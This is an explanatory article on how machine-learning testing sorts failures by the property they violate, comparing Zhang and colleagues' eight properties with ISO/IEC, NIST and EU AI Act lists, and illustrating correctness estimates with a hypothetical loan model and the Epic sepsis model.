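# Classifying machine-learning failures by the property they violate: correctness, relevance, robustness, security, efficiency, fairness, interpretability and privacy

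## Faults, failures and the testing of trained models

In machine learning, a program learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of following a rule that a developer wrote. The result is a trained model. A model can fail by giving wrong answers, changing its answer when an input changes slightly, leaking private records, running too slowly, or working worse for one group of people than for another.

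In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of research on testing machine-learning systems, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) sorted failures by the requirement each one violates. They list eight requirements, which they call testing properties: correctness, model relevance, robustness, security, data privacy, efficiency, fairness and interpretability. The scheme takes its terms from both machine learning and software testing, which sometimes use the same word differently. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), for example, machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate how accurate its predictions are, while software testers check a system for a range of qualities, including correctness.

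### How a model is learned and judged

A hypothetical lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay. Its record of each past borrower contains features, such as income, existing debt and loan size, and a label, in this case whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, and about 120 of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed deal with it.

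A developer writes a learning program, usually on top of a framework, a library such as PyTorch or scikit-learn that supplies ready-made algorithms. The program adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's predictions match the labels well. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the basis of a professional exam for software testers, describes the steps for a neural network. The numbers, called weights, start out small and random. The program feeds the training records through the network, compares each output with the known label, and uses the error to correct the weights, typically over many passes. The trained model contains no line of code that explains why a given applicant is a bad risk.

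A high score on the training records shows little about how a model will perform on new applicants. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, points out that a model with enough freedom can memorise its training data like a lookup table, and so predict every past borrower correctly but fail on new ones. Developers therefore split their records into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings, and keep the test data for a final check. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in development, because data used to choose a model have already influenced it.

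Even small breaches of this rule can greatly inflate a model's test score. Kästner gives an example with 200 records of random numbers, 10,000 features per record and labels assigned at random, so no model should do better than a coin toss. If the developer picks the 25 features that best match the labels before setting the test records aside, the model scores 76% on the test.

The lender properly tests the model on 1,000 past applicants held back from training and finds that it is right for 900 of them.

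The 90% is an estimate for a particular data distribution, meaning the population of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the cases come. It applies to future applicants only if they come from the same distribution as the 1,000, an assumption that, as Kästner notes, often goes unstated. The lender has reason to doubt this assumption because it knows the outcome only for people who received a loan, so everyone it turned down is missing from both the training data and the test data. Repeat customers would be another problem, because several loans to the same person are not independent cases. In a medical example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the model has to work on a new person.

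### Test oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that recognises leap years. A tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". The oracle is the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The tester can easily apply this rule to confirm that the output is correct.

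The lender has no rule that gives the correct answer for each loan, and if it had one it would not need a model. This is the test oracle problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) says that for many systems, the only way to check an answer is to repeat the work that produced it. A loan's label eventually provides a check, but only once the borrower has repaid or defaulted. In many other tasks people have to supply the labels by hand, and Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually hire labelling firms for this, which can be expensive.

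The best-known partial substitute for knowing the correct output is the metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change when the input changes. The sine of *x* always equals the sine of π − *x*, so if a program returns different numbers for the two, a tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing either value. If a loan model judges each applicant separately, shuffling the applicants should not change anyone's prediction. A check like this can expose a fault, but it cannot confirm that any particular prediction is right.

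Oracles can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that every test run uses the oracle without checking it, so its faults go unnoticed. Suppose a clerk entered 30 of the lender's 1,000 test loans as defaults when the borrowers had repaid. Then up to 30 of the model's 100 apparent errors are correct predictions.

### Fault and failure

A fault is a defect in the data, code, configuration or framework used to build a model. A failure is observed system behaviour, caused by a fault, that does not meet a requirement.

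The distinction comes from conventional software engineering. *Mutation Testing framework for Machine Learning* (2021) reproduces the definitions in a 1990 IEEE glossary, where a fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, and a failure is a system's inability to perform its required functions within specified performance requirements. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. Course slides from the University of Waterloo list three conditions for a fault to affect the output: execution must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's state incorrect, and the incorrect state must carry through to the output. If the lender's software misreads incomes above a million, the fault has no effect until someone with such an income applies, and even then it has no visible effect if the model would predict repayment for both the true income and the misread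 one.

A fault in a machine-learning system may lie outside the code. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it is free of bugs, because somebody misconfigured the training or used an unrepresentative training set. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) counts crashes, hangs and corrupted data as failures, as well as wrong answers.

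The bigger change is that one wrong answer is no longer a failure in itself. A date function that gets a single date wrong has a bug, but a model that misjudges a single borrower may be working as well as anyone hoped. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) warns that a misclassification does not necessarily indicate a bug. Whether the loan model's 100 errors in 1,000 predictions amount to a failure depends on the lender's requirements. The model passes if the lender required 850 correct predictions, but fails if it required 950. There is no general standard either. Kästner remarks that 99% accuracy may be exceptionally good for predicting the course of a cancer and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions.

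Sources disagree about why a single answer is such weak evidence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) holds that conventional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning violates both assumptions. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also list non-determinism first among their reasons for statistical testing, since the same input may not always produce the same output. Kästner rejects this explanation because most trained models do return the same output every time, and repeating an input doesn't help the tester find out whether the output is correct. In Kästner's view, testers lack a specification, a statement of which output is correct for each input. Kästner seems to be right about the loan model. If it wrongly predicts that someone will default, running it again on that person produces the same mistake. Non-determinism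 matters more for systems that keep learning after release or pick their outputs partly at random.

Zhang and colleagues mostly write "bug" rather than "fault" or "failure". They define a machine-learning bug as any imperfection in a machine-learning item that causes a gap between the existing and the required conditions. That is a fault, but just before the definition they use "bug" for the gap itself, which is a failure. Kästner argues for dropping the term "model bug" because it carries over the expectation from ordinary software that every wrong output is a defect. The ambiguity matters here because the eight properties classify requirements, and therefore failures, but not the faults that cause them.

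### Three questions about a failure

From their definition of a bug, Zhang and colleagues derive three ways of sorting tests.

- *Property*: which requirement does the system violate?
- *Component*: where does the fault lie? It may be in the data (too few records, wrong labels, records that do not resemble future cases), in the learning program (a badly chosen algorithm, a typing error) or in the framework underneath.
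- *Workflow*: which testing activity finds the problem? Before release, testers generate inputs, look for an oracle, run the tests and judge whether they have tested enough. After release, they can monitor the running system, or split users between an old and a new model and compare the results, which is known as A/B testing.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. Suppose the lender requires 850 correct predictions in 1,000, and the first 1,000 loans after launch show that the model was right for only 700. The model has violated the correctness requirement, but the faulty component is still unknown. The fault could be in the data, if one branch entered monthly incomes in the training records where the others entered yearly ones. It could also be in the learning program, if it converts some incomes twice, or in the framework, if a routine silently turns large numbers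 into zeros. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a similar list of common causes of incorrect results: bugs in the implementation, badly chosen features, wrong settings and noise in the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that low accuracy typically results from several components at once.

Even if the monthly incomes are to blame, that does not determine which activity will find them. A check that every income falls within a plausible range might catch them before training, and monitoring might catch them months after launch. The test on held-out records could miss them completely if those records came from the same branches, because they would contain the same mixture of monthly and yearly figures.

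The faulty component does not determine which property is violated either. If the branch with the monthly incomes serves mostly one ethnic group, the model might be right for 900 applicants in 1,000 overall but for far fewer in that group. The same fault would then cause a fairness failure but not a correctness failure.

The three answers are independent only in this logical sense, and in practice some combinations are much more common than others. Zhang and colleagues concede that the properties are "not strictly independent" in their root causes, but treat them separately because they show up differently in a system's behaviour.

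Dussa-Zieger and colleagues state that there is no standard way to categorise machine-learning risks, and they offer two options. The first divides risks among development, input data and the finished model, which is close to sorting failures by component. The second uses a published list of quality characteristics, which is close to sorting failures by the property they violate.

### Eight questions for one model

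The table puts each property into a plain sentence and asks one question of the loan model.

| Property | What it requires | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The model gives the right answer often enough on future cases. | How many of the next 1,000 applicants will it judge correctly? |
| Model relevance | The learning method is neither too complex nor too simple for the data. | Did the model pick up general patterns of repayment, or memorise past borrowers? |
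| Robustness | The system stays correct when its inputs, training data or program change somewhat. | Does the prediction hold if an applicant rounds their income to the nearest hundred? |
| Security | The system withstands people who manipulate it or gain illegal access to it. | Can a fraudster fill in the form so as to trick the model into predicting repayment? |
| Data privacy | The system keeps private data private. | Can an outsider work out from the predictions that a certain person was in the training records? |
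| Efficiency | Training and prediction are fast enough. | Does the answer arrive while the applicant is still waiting? |
| Fairness | The system does not disadvantage people for characteristics such as race or sex. | Is the model wrong equally often for men and for women? |
| Interpretability | An observer can understand what caused a decision. | Can the lender tell a refused applicant the reason? |

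The figure of 900 in 1,000 bears directly on only the first question, and even there it is an estimate from past cases. The lender has not yet collected the evidence needed to answer the others. For model relevance, it could start by comparing the test score with the score on the training records. Testing robustness requires randomly altered inputs, while testing security requires inputs altered by someone trying to cheat. The fairness question requires each applicant's sex, which the lender may never have recorded. To measure efficiency, the lender has to time the model, and to assess interpretability, it has to show people the explanations and find out whether they understand them.

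## How the list was drawn up, and how standards divide quality differently

Zhang and colleagues took the eight properties from the research they were surveying, not from an experiment. Other groups have made similar lists by reading standards and papers and deciding which ideas belong together. Such a list is good evidence of what specialists worry about, but weaker evidence of how failures really divide, because specialists who start from other documents arrive at other lists.

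### Where the eight properties came from

Zhang and colleagues introduce the list as "some typical properties that the literature has considered", but they do not explain how they drew it up. They do not report which other properties they considered, why they merged or split any, or whether a second team reading the same papers would have chosen the same eight. The word "some" suggests they did not think the list was complete.

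The list's definitions come from several traditions. Its definition of robustness is adapted from an entry in an IEEE glossary of software engineering. Its definition of privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. The list gives no single definition of fairness, citing the lack of a firm consensus.

They then divided the properties into functional requirements, meaning what a system must do, and non-functional requirements, meaning how well, safely or efficiently it must do it. Correctness and model relevance are functional, while efficiency, robustness, fairness and interpretability are non-functional. Security and data privacy appear in neither group, although each has its own subsection. They say in a footnote that they follow the software-engineering community in treating robustness as non-functional. This choice is debatable. If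 an applicant in the loan example rounds their income to the nearest hundred and the model's prediction flips from "repay" to "default", one of the two predictions must be wrong, which looks like a functional failure.

The list also influenced which papers entered the survey. Zhang and colleagues searched three databases for the name of each property together with "test" or "bug". Survey authors who search for their own categories are likely to find them. Neither security nor any property missing from the list, such as whether a user can overrule the system, had its own search. They name seven properties as search terms, but their total of 81 searches covers only six.

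The circularity did little harm at this stage, because the property searches returned 304 hits but supplied only 5 of the 144 papers in the survey. All the keyword searches together supplied 50 papers. Another 59 came from related work cited in papers already found, and 35 came from researchers contacted by email.

The rules for including a paper probably mattered more. A paper had to meet at least one of four criteria, three of which refer to the properties. A paper about overruling a system could still qualify, for instance as a general discussion of testing, but the survey had no heading for it. So the survey can show how research is spread over the eight properties, but not that eight is the right number.

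Separating the properties by visible behaviour makes sense for testers, even though the properties share root causes, because testers see the behaviour first and may never find the cause. Zhang and colleagues do not apply this separation consistently. They describe low robustness as one cause of security problems, survey only the security problems related to robustness, and review the two properties together.

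### From software quality to AI quality

Standards bodies listed the qualities of software long before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a quality model for software, ISO/IEC 25010, which replaced ISO/IEC 9126. A quality model is a list of characteristics, each with sub-characteristics. Reliability, for example, includes availability and recoverability. Buyers and developers can use the list to agree on terms and check for missing requirements.

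ISO/IEC 25059 extends this model to AI systems. Its first edition, *Software engineering* (2023), builds on the 2011 version of ISO/IEC 25010. It covers both product quality (the system itself) and quality in use (what happens when people use the system).

The main change to an existing idea concerns functional correctness. It is still defined as the degree to which a product gives correct results with the needed precision, but the definition now has a note saying that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all circumstances. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), a draft of the first edition, explains that machine-learning systems have an expected error rate, so testers must measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully.

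The first edition also added five sub-characteristics of product quality:

- *User controllability*: a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
- *Intervenability*: an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.
- *Functional adaptability*: the system can learn from data or from the results of its earlier actions, and use this in later predictions.
- *Robustness*: the system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances.
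- *Transparency*: the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system.

Functional adaptability is unusual because more of it is not always better. ISO/IEC warn that a system may reinforce its own earlier choices, as a loan model could if it kept learning only from the loans it approved.

Fairness appears alongside accountability, privacy, the rule of law and labour practices in a note to "societal and ethical risk mitigation", a sub-characteristic of quality in use. It has no entry of its own, so a lender who used the headings as a checklist could easily overlook it.

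A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation, but the 2023 edition remains in force for now. National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026, and the European standards committee CEN circulated the same text under the title *Software engineering* (2025). An online summary, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, already refers to a final draft.

The draft aligns the model with the 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 25010, which made safety a separate characteristic that includes whether a system fails safely and warns of hazards. The draft also adds environmental sustainability under performance efficiency, and a separate quality model for AI services, which covers, for example, whether a provider can adapt the service to a customer. It defines robustness as maintaining functional correctness, whereas the 2022 draft's definition referred to performance. The new definition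 is closer to that of Zhang and colleagues, who measure robustness by how much correctness a system loses when something changes.

Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, reviewed 33 studies, and in 13 of them the main problem was the limits of existing quality models. Criticisms of the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 include that it adds too few AI-specific sub-characteristics, supplies no metrics or thresholds, lacks specific testing methods and leaves gaps when compared with the EU's AI Act. These criticisms call for some caution, because the researchers in 11 of the 13 studies went on to extend a quality model or propose a new one, so they had a reason to find the old one lacking.

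Another standards body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), supports the complaint about methods. Its *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) calls the lack of instructions for detecting and avoiding quality problems a "fundamental deficiency" of existing standards, though ETSI was offering its own guidance as the remedy. ISO/IEC (2024) have published a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058, with a method for evaluating AI systems, which may answer part of the complaint.

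### Ordering tests by risk

A quality model helps the lender see what it could test, but not what to test first. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (*Artificial intelligence*, November 2025) bases that order on risk, which it defines as the combination of how likely a negative event is and how severe it would be. Testers identify the risks, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, rank them, and choose how to treat each one.

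Suppose the lender's model could fail in two ways. It might take a few seconds too long on busy days, which is likely but would only annoy applicants. It might also refuse far too many people from one ethnic group, which may be less likely but would harm those applicants and could break the law. Both failures violate a property on the list, but the list gives the lender no reason to test for one before the other, whereas a risk assessment would probably put the fairness test first.

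Sorting by property and sorting by component work together as two steps in one procedure. ISO/IEC suggest using the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010 and 25059 as a checklist for finding risks. Testers can then assign each risk to a part of the system, such as the data, model, inputs or outputs, to help them choose a kind of test. For AI systems, the specification adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual test levels. These typically come after individual code units are tested and before the parts are put together.

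Testing cannot treat some risks, such as a project's lack of trained designers. Treating one risk can also create or increase another. ISO/IEC say testers need not choose between risks and requirements, because failing to meet requirements is itself a major risk for most projects.

### Sorting 163 attributes

The most fully documented of these lists comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) aim to separate the qualities of a machine-learning component from those of the system around it. They define a component as the trained model together with the software that prepares its inputs and, in some cases, its outputs. Zhang and colleagues use the word differently, to mean a place where a fault can lie.

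They object that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes the two levels. One of its sub-characteristics is co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment with other products without harming them. A model's developers cannot test this because they do not have the other products. They may not even know what those products are, since companies often give model development to a separate team or an outside firm.

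The team built its list in five steps.

1. *Extraction.* They copied 163 quality attributes, word for word, from three ISO/IEC standards and two studies. One study came from the travel company Booking.com and the other from academic researchers. A third study also qualified, but it contained only part of its list, and its authors did not reply to a request for the rest.
2. *Removing duplicates.* Four team members, two from software engineering and two from data science, wrote each attribute on a card and put matching cards together. This left 80 groups of between one and seven cards.
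3. *Judging the level.* Each member marked every group as something testable on the component, something that belongs to the system but places requirements on the component, or something testable only on the whole system. A group could receive both of the first two marks.
4. *Definition.* They kept the 44 groups testable on the component and rewrote them as 35 distinct attributes.
5. *Categorisation.* They sorted the 35 into categories, with a fifth member joining to help settle disagreements. They dropped trustworthiness because it combines several other attributes. Further rounds of discussion reduced the list to 30 attributes in 7 categories.

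The third step is the only one for which Lewis and colleagues measured agreement. Their initial Fleiss' kappa was 0.539. This statistic compares the observed agreement between several raters, *P*, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.539 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time. Lewis and colleagues describe their agreement as moderate. They had not expected a high figure from people with such different backgrounds, and they discussed every disputed group until they agreed.

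Even with the definitions in front of them, the raters at first often disagreed about the level at which an attribute belongs. The four colleagues later reached a consensus, but another four might have reached a different one.

Of the 44 groups testable on the component, 40 were also marked as system qualities that place requirements on it. Response time, for example, can be both. Suppose the lender promises every applicant an answer within ten seconds. That time covers the web form, a query to a credit bureau, the model's prediction and the page that displays the result, so the lender can check the promise only on the whole system. But it can derive a limit of half a second for the model, and the developers can test that limit on the model alone.

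This sorting removed some attributes. One was scalability, the ability to cope with growing demand, which the team unanimously treated as a quality of the system. Practitioners they later surveyed nevertheless named it among the important attributes.

All of Zhang and colleagues' eight properties except model relevance have a recognisable counterpart among the 30 attributes. Efficiency becomes two attributes, response time and use of resources. Interpretability also becomes two, one for showing how inputs relate to outputs and one for explaining outputs in human terms. The additions include whether developers can retrain the model on new data, whether the same input produces an equivalent output each time, and whether the model supplies the information people need to monitor it.

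Zhang and colleagues distinguish less carefully between component and system. They describe the properties as conditions for a trained model, but define robustness and security for a whole machine-learning system. In *Testing ML-based Systems*, Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) disagree with Zhang and colleagues' focus and argue that testing machine learning always includes testing the software around the model. A wrong prediction may have no consequences if the rest of the system handles it, or it may lead to a serious failure. If a loan officer reviews every refusal, many of the model's wrong refusals may never reach an applicant.

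### Four lists compared

Two further lists come from public authorities. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so the loan model would be one of them.

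The table shows how all three documents cover the eight properties, then four other qualities. The ISO/IEC column follows the draft second edition. A dash means the document has no separate entry for that quality.

| Quality | ISO/IEC 25059 | NIST framework | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Functional correctness | Valid and reliable | Accuracy |
| Model relevance | – | – | – |
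| Robustness | Robustness, under reliability | Part of "valid and reliable" | Robustness |
| Security | Security | Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity |
| Data privacy | Confidentiality, under security; privacy in a note | Privacy-enhanced | Only attacks on confidentiality |
| Efficiency | Performance efficiency | – | – |
| Fairness | Only in a note | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Only biased feedback loops |
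| Interpretability | Explainability, in a note | Explainable and interpretable | – |
| *Not among the eight:* safety | Safety (new in the draft) | Safe | – |
| *Not among the eight:* human control | User controllability; intervenability | – | – (Article 14 covers it) |
| *Not among the eight:* transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent | – (Article 13 covers it) |
| *Not among the eight:* ease of change | Maintainability; flexibility | – | – |

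Correctness, robustness and security appear in every column, but the lists are not independent, so their agreement counts for less. ISO/IEC 25059 inherits most of its entries from ISO/IEC 25010, and the Software Engineering Institute's team started from both. One group may have copied a shared entry from another.

Safety, human control and transparency depend heavily on what surrounds a model, so a list drawn up with the trained model in mind is likely to leave them out. A loan officer can overturn a model's refusal only if the lender's software has a button for it and a rule allows the officer to press it. Nor can a tester judge from a wrong prediction alone whether it is dangerous, because the danger depends on what the system does next. The difference over transparency is also partly a matter of wording. Zhang and colleagues use the word for one aspect of interpretability, how a model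 works, while in ISO/IEC 25059 it means that the right people receive information about the system, which could include its design goals or its training data.

Only Zhang and colleagues list model relevance. Others probably omit it because it describes how well a learning method suits the data, which users cannot observe. An applicant may notice a wrong refusal, but not that the model was too flexible for its training data. Poor relevance therefore looks more like a fault, which causes failures, than a kind of failure.

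Article 15 attaches duties to some of the qualities in the other documents but adds no qualities of its own. For example, providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The only requirement about bias applies to systems that continue to learn after release, whose developers must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This resembles ISO/IEC's warning about systems that reinforce their own choices.

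### What ETSI kept of the eight

ETSI came close to adopting the list. The draft by Grossmann and colleagues, written for the KI-LOK research project and stored on ETSI's document server, has a chapter on quality attributes with a heading for each of the eight properties, plus one for learnability and one for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most of the headings have no text under them.

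This draft probably evolved into the report that ETSI published in February 2025. The two introductions share whole sentences, and Fraunhofer FOKUS, where Grossmann worked, states in *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* that it developed the published report with partners.

The published ETSI report cites Zhang and colleagues but uses a different list of seven criteria: model relevance, correctness, robustness, avoidance of unwanted bias, information security, safeguards against exploitation, and explainability. The chapter then adds a separate section on "security from vulnerabilities", which brings the total back to eight, three of them about security. There is no criterion for efficiency or privacy, although the report touches on privacy when it lists the possibility of tracing a model's outputs back to its training data among the causes of poor information security.

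The published report kept the term "model relevance" but changed its meaning. The 2021 draft describes it as "Overfitting, ability to generalize", which matches the meaning in Zhang and colleagues. In the published report, it is the extent to which a model is applicable to a specific task, and it covers the intended use, the data and who is accountable for the results. ETSI therefore treats relevance as a subjective judgement that needs the people involved, whereas Zhang and colleagues define it as a difference between two quantities. A loan model that has memorised past borrowers has poor relevance in the earlier sense, while a sound loan model used to set insurance premiums has poor relevance in ETSI's.

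## Correctness and model relevance: definitions and their limits

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for each of their two functional properties, correctness and model relevance. The correctness formula is sound as long as testers remember what it leaves out. The relevance formula is harder to defend because nobody can calculate one of its two terms, and large neural networks often work well with far more capacity than the formula seems to allow.

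### What 900 correct predictions establish

The correctness of a model *h* is the probability that its prediction matches the true label on future data:

*E*(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

*D* is the distribution of future cases, *h*(*x*) is the prediction for case *x*, and *c*(*x*) is the true label. Nobody can observe this probability, because the future cases have not happened yet. Testers estimate it with the empirical correctness, the share of *m* test cases in which the prediction equals the label:

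*Ê*(*h*) = (number of test cases with *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *m*

The lender's 900 correct predictions in 1,000 give an estimated correctness of 0.90. Another 1,000 applicants from the same population would probably give a slightly different estimate. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 88.1% to 91.9%. If the lender drew many test samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correctness. With only 100 applicants and the same score, the interval would run from 84.1% to 95.9%.

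The interval can change the verdict on a model. If the lender requires 85%, the whole interval lies above the requirement. If it requires 89%, the model's score is high enough, but the true correctness could easily be too low. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, turn this comparison into an index:

index = (score − required minimum) / (score − lower end of the interval)

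An index below 1 means that the interval extends below the requirement, and Albertini and colleagues rate anything above 2 as excellent. The loan model scores about 2.7 against a requirement of 85% and about 0.5 against 89%. They find the interval by bootstrapping, in which a program draws 1,000 new samples from the test sample, with replacement, and records how much the score varies. They applied the method to two industrial systems and interviewed four practitioners, who liked the index and found the method suitable. These opinions are not evidence that the index predicts how a system performs after release.

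All these calculations account only for random sampling error. They assume that the sample resembles future data, that the labels are right and that all errors are equally serious.

Suppose 800 of the test applicants have salaried jobs and 200 are self-employed. The model is right for 94% of the salaried applicants and 74% of the self-employed ones, so its overall correctness is 90%. If an advertising campaign then brings in equal numbers of both, overall correctness falls to 84%, well below the interval, even though correctness within each group is unchanged. A larger test sample from the old population would only have narrowed the interval around 90%.

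Wrong labels can distort measured accuracy as much as sampling error can. If a clerk mislabelled 30 of the 1,000 test loans, the true number of correct predictions could be as high as 930. It could also be as low as 870 if the model made the same 30 mistakes, which is quite possible if the clerk also labelled the training data. This range is wider than the interval from sampling.

The formula also weights all errors equally, regardless of their consequences. Two loan models that each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions are both 90% correct, but their mistakes can cost the lender very different amounts. Suppose Model A refuses 80 people who would have repaid and accepts 20 who default, while Model B refuses 20 who would have repaid and accepts 80 who default. If refusing a good customer costs the lender $500 in lost interest and a default costs $5,000, Model A's mistakes cost $140,000 and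 Model B's cost $410,000.

When some errors are worse than others, testers can choose another measure. Recall is the share of actual cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. One of Albertini and colleagues' two systems detects credit card fraud, where a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, so the requirement was a recall of at least 98%. But a model can achieve perfect recall by flagging every transaction, so a recall target also needs a limit on false alarms.

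### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals shows how much these assumptions can matter. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, developed the model, which repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

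Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers left out scores that came too late to be predictions and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, about two thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and only 12% of these involved sepsis.

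Correctness alone would have been a very poor measure here. The system correctly raised or withheld an alert in 79.6% of hospitalisations. A useless system that never raised an alert would have been right in 93.4% of them, because sepsis is rare.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh says that Epic's definition is not the one that matters to patients, but does not say that Epic miscalculated.

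According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the study's researchers had used a different definition of sepsis, had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had ignored two earlier studies. The calibration objection is only partly convincing. Rescaling the scores would not change the AUC, which depends only on their order, but retraining the model on local data could.

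A follow-up study of 77,000 adults at the same medical centre makes the problem of timing clearer. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. The three calculations used the same model and patients and differed only in *D*, the moments at which the model had to be right. Since doctors need a warning before they suspect sepsis themselves, 53% is probably closest to the model's practical value.

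The result in Michigan fits a wider pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found a pooled AUC of 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The site with the lowest AUC supplied 233,875 cases and had a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.55, so sampling error explains almost none of the difference between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

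Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Epic's spokesperson said that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the revision on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The revised model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. False alarms remained common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

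Even these better results depend on what the researchers counted. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted each hospital encounter as one case, but only 0.72 to 0.83 when they counted every prediction during the stay separately. On Epic's advice, they also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

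The labels also remain imperfect. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and would then help create the label that confirms it. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed steady after the hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

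### What capacity means

Model relevance concerns the learning method instead of its answers. Zhang and colleagues define it as a difference between two capacities:

*f* = |*R*(*D*, *A*) − *R*′(*D*, *A*′)|

*R* is the smallest capacity that any learning algorithm needs for the data, and *R*′ is the capacity of the algorithm under test. Capacity is roughly how many different functions an algorithm can choose from. A loan model that can only compare income with a single cut-off has much less capacity than a large neural network.

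The name is confusing, because a larger *f* means lower relevance. The absolute value also hides the direction of the mismatch. If the data require a capacity of 5, algorithms with capacities of 1 and 9 both have an *f* of 4. The first would probably underfit (be too simple to capture the pattern), and the second would probably overfit (learn the noise in the training data as well). A developer would have to fix these problems in opposite ways.

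Zhang and colleagues name two measures of capacity. One is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can shatter. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling them, some function in the class produces exactly those labels.

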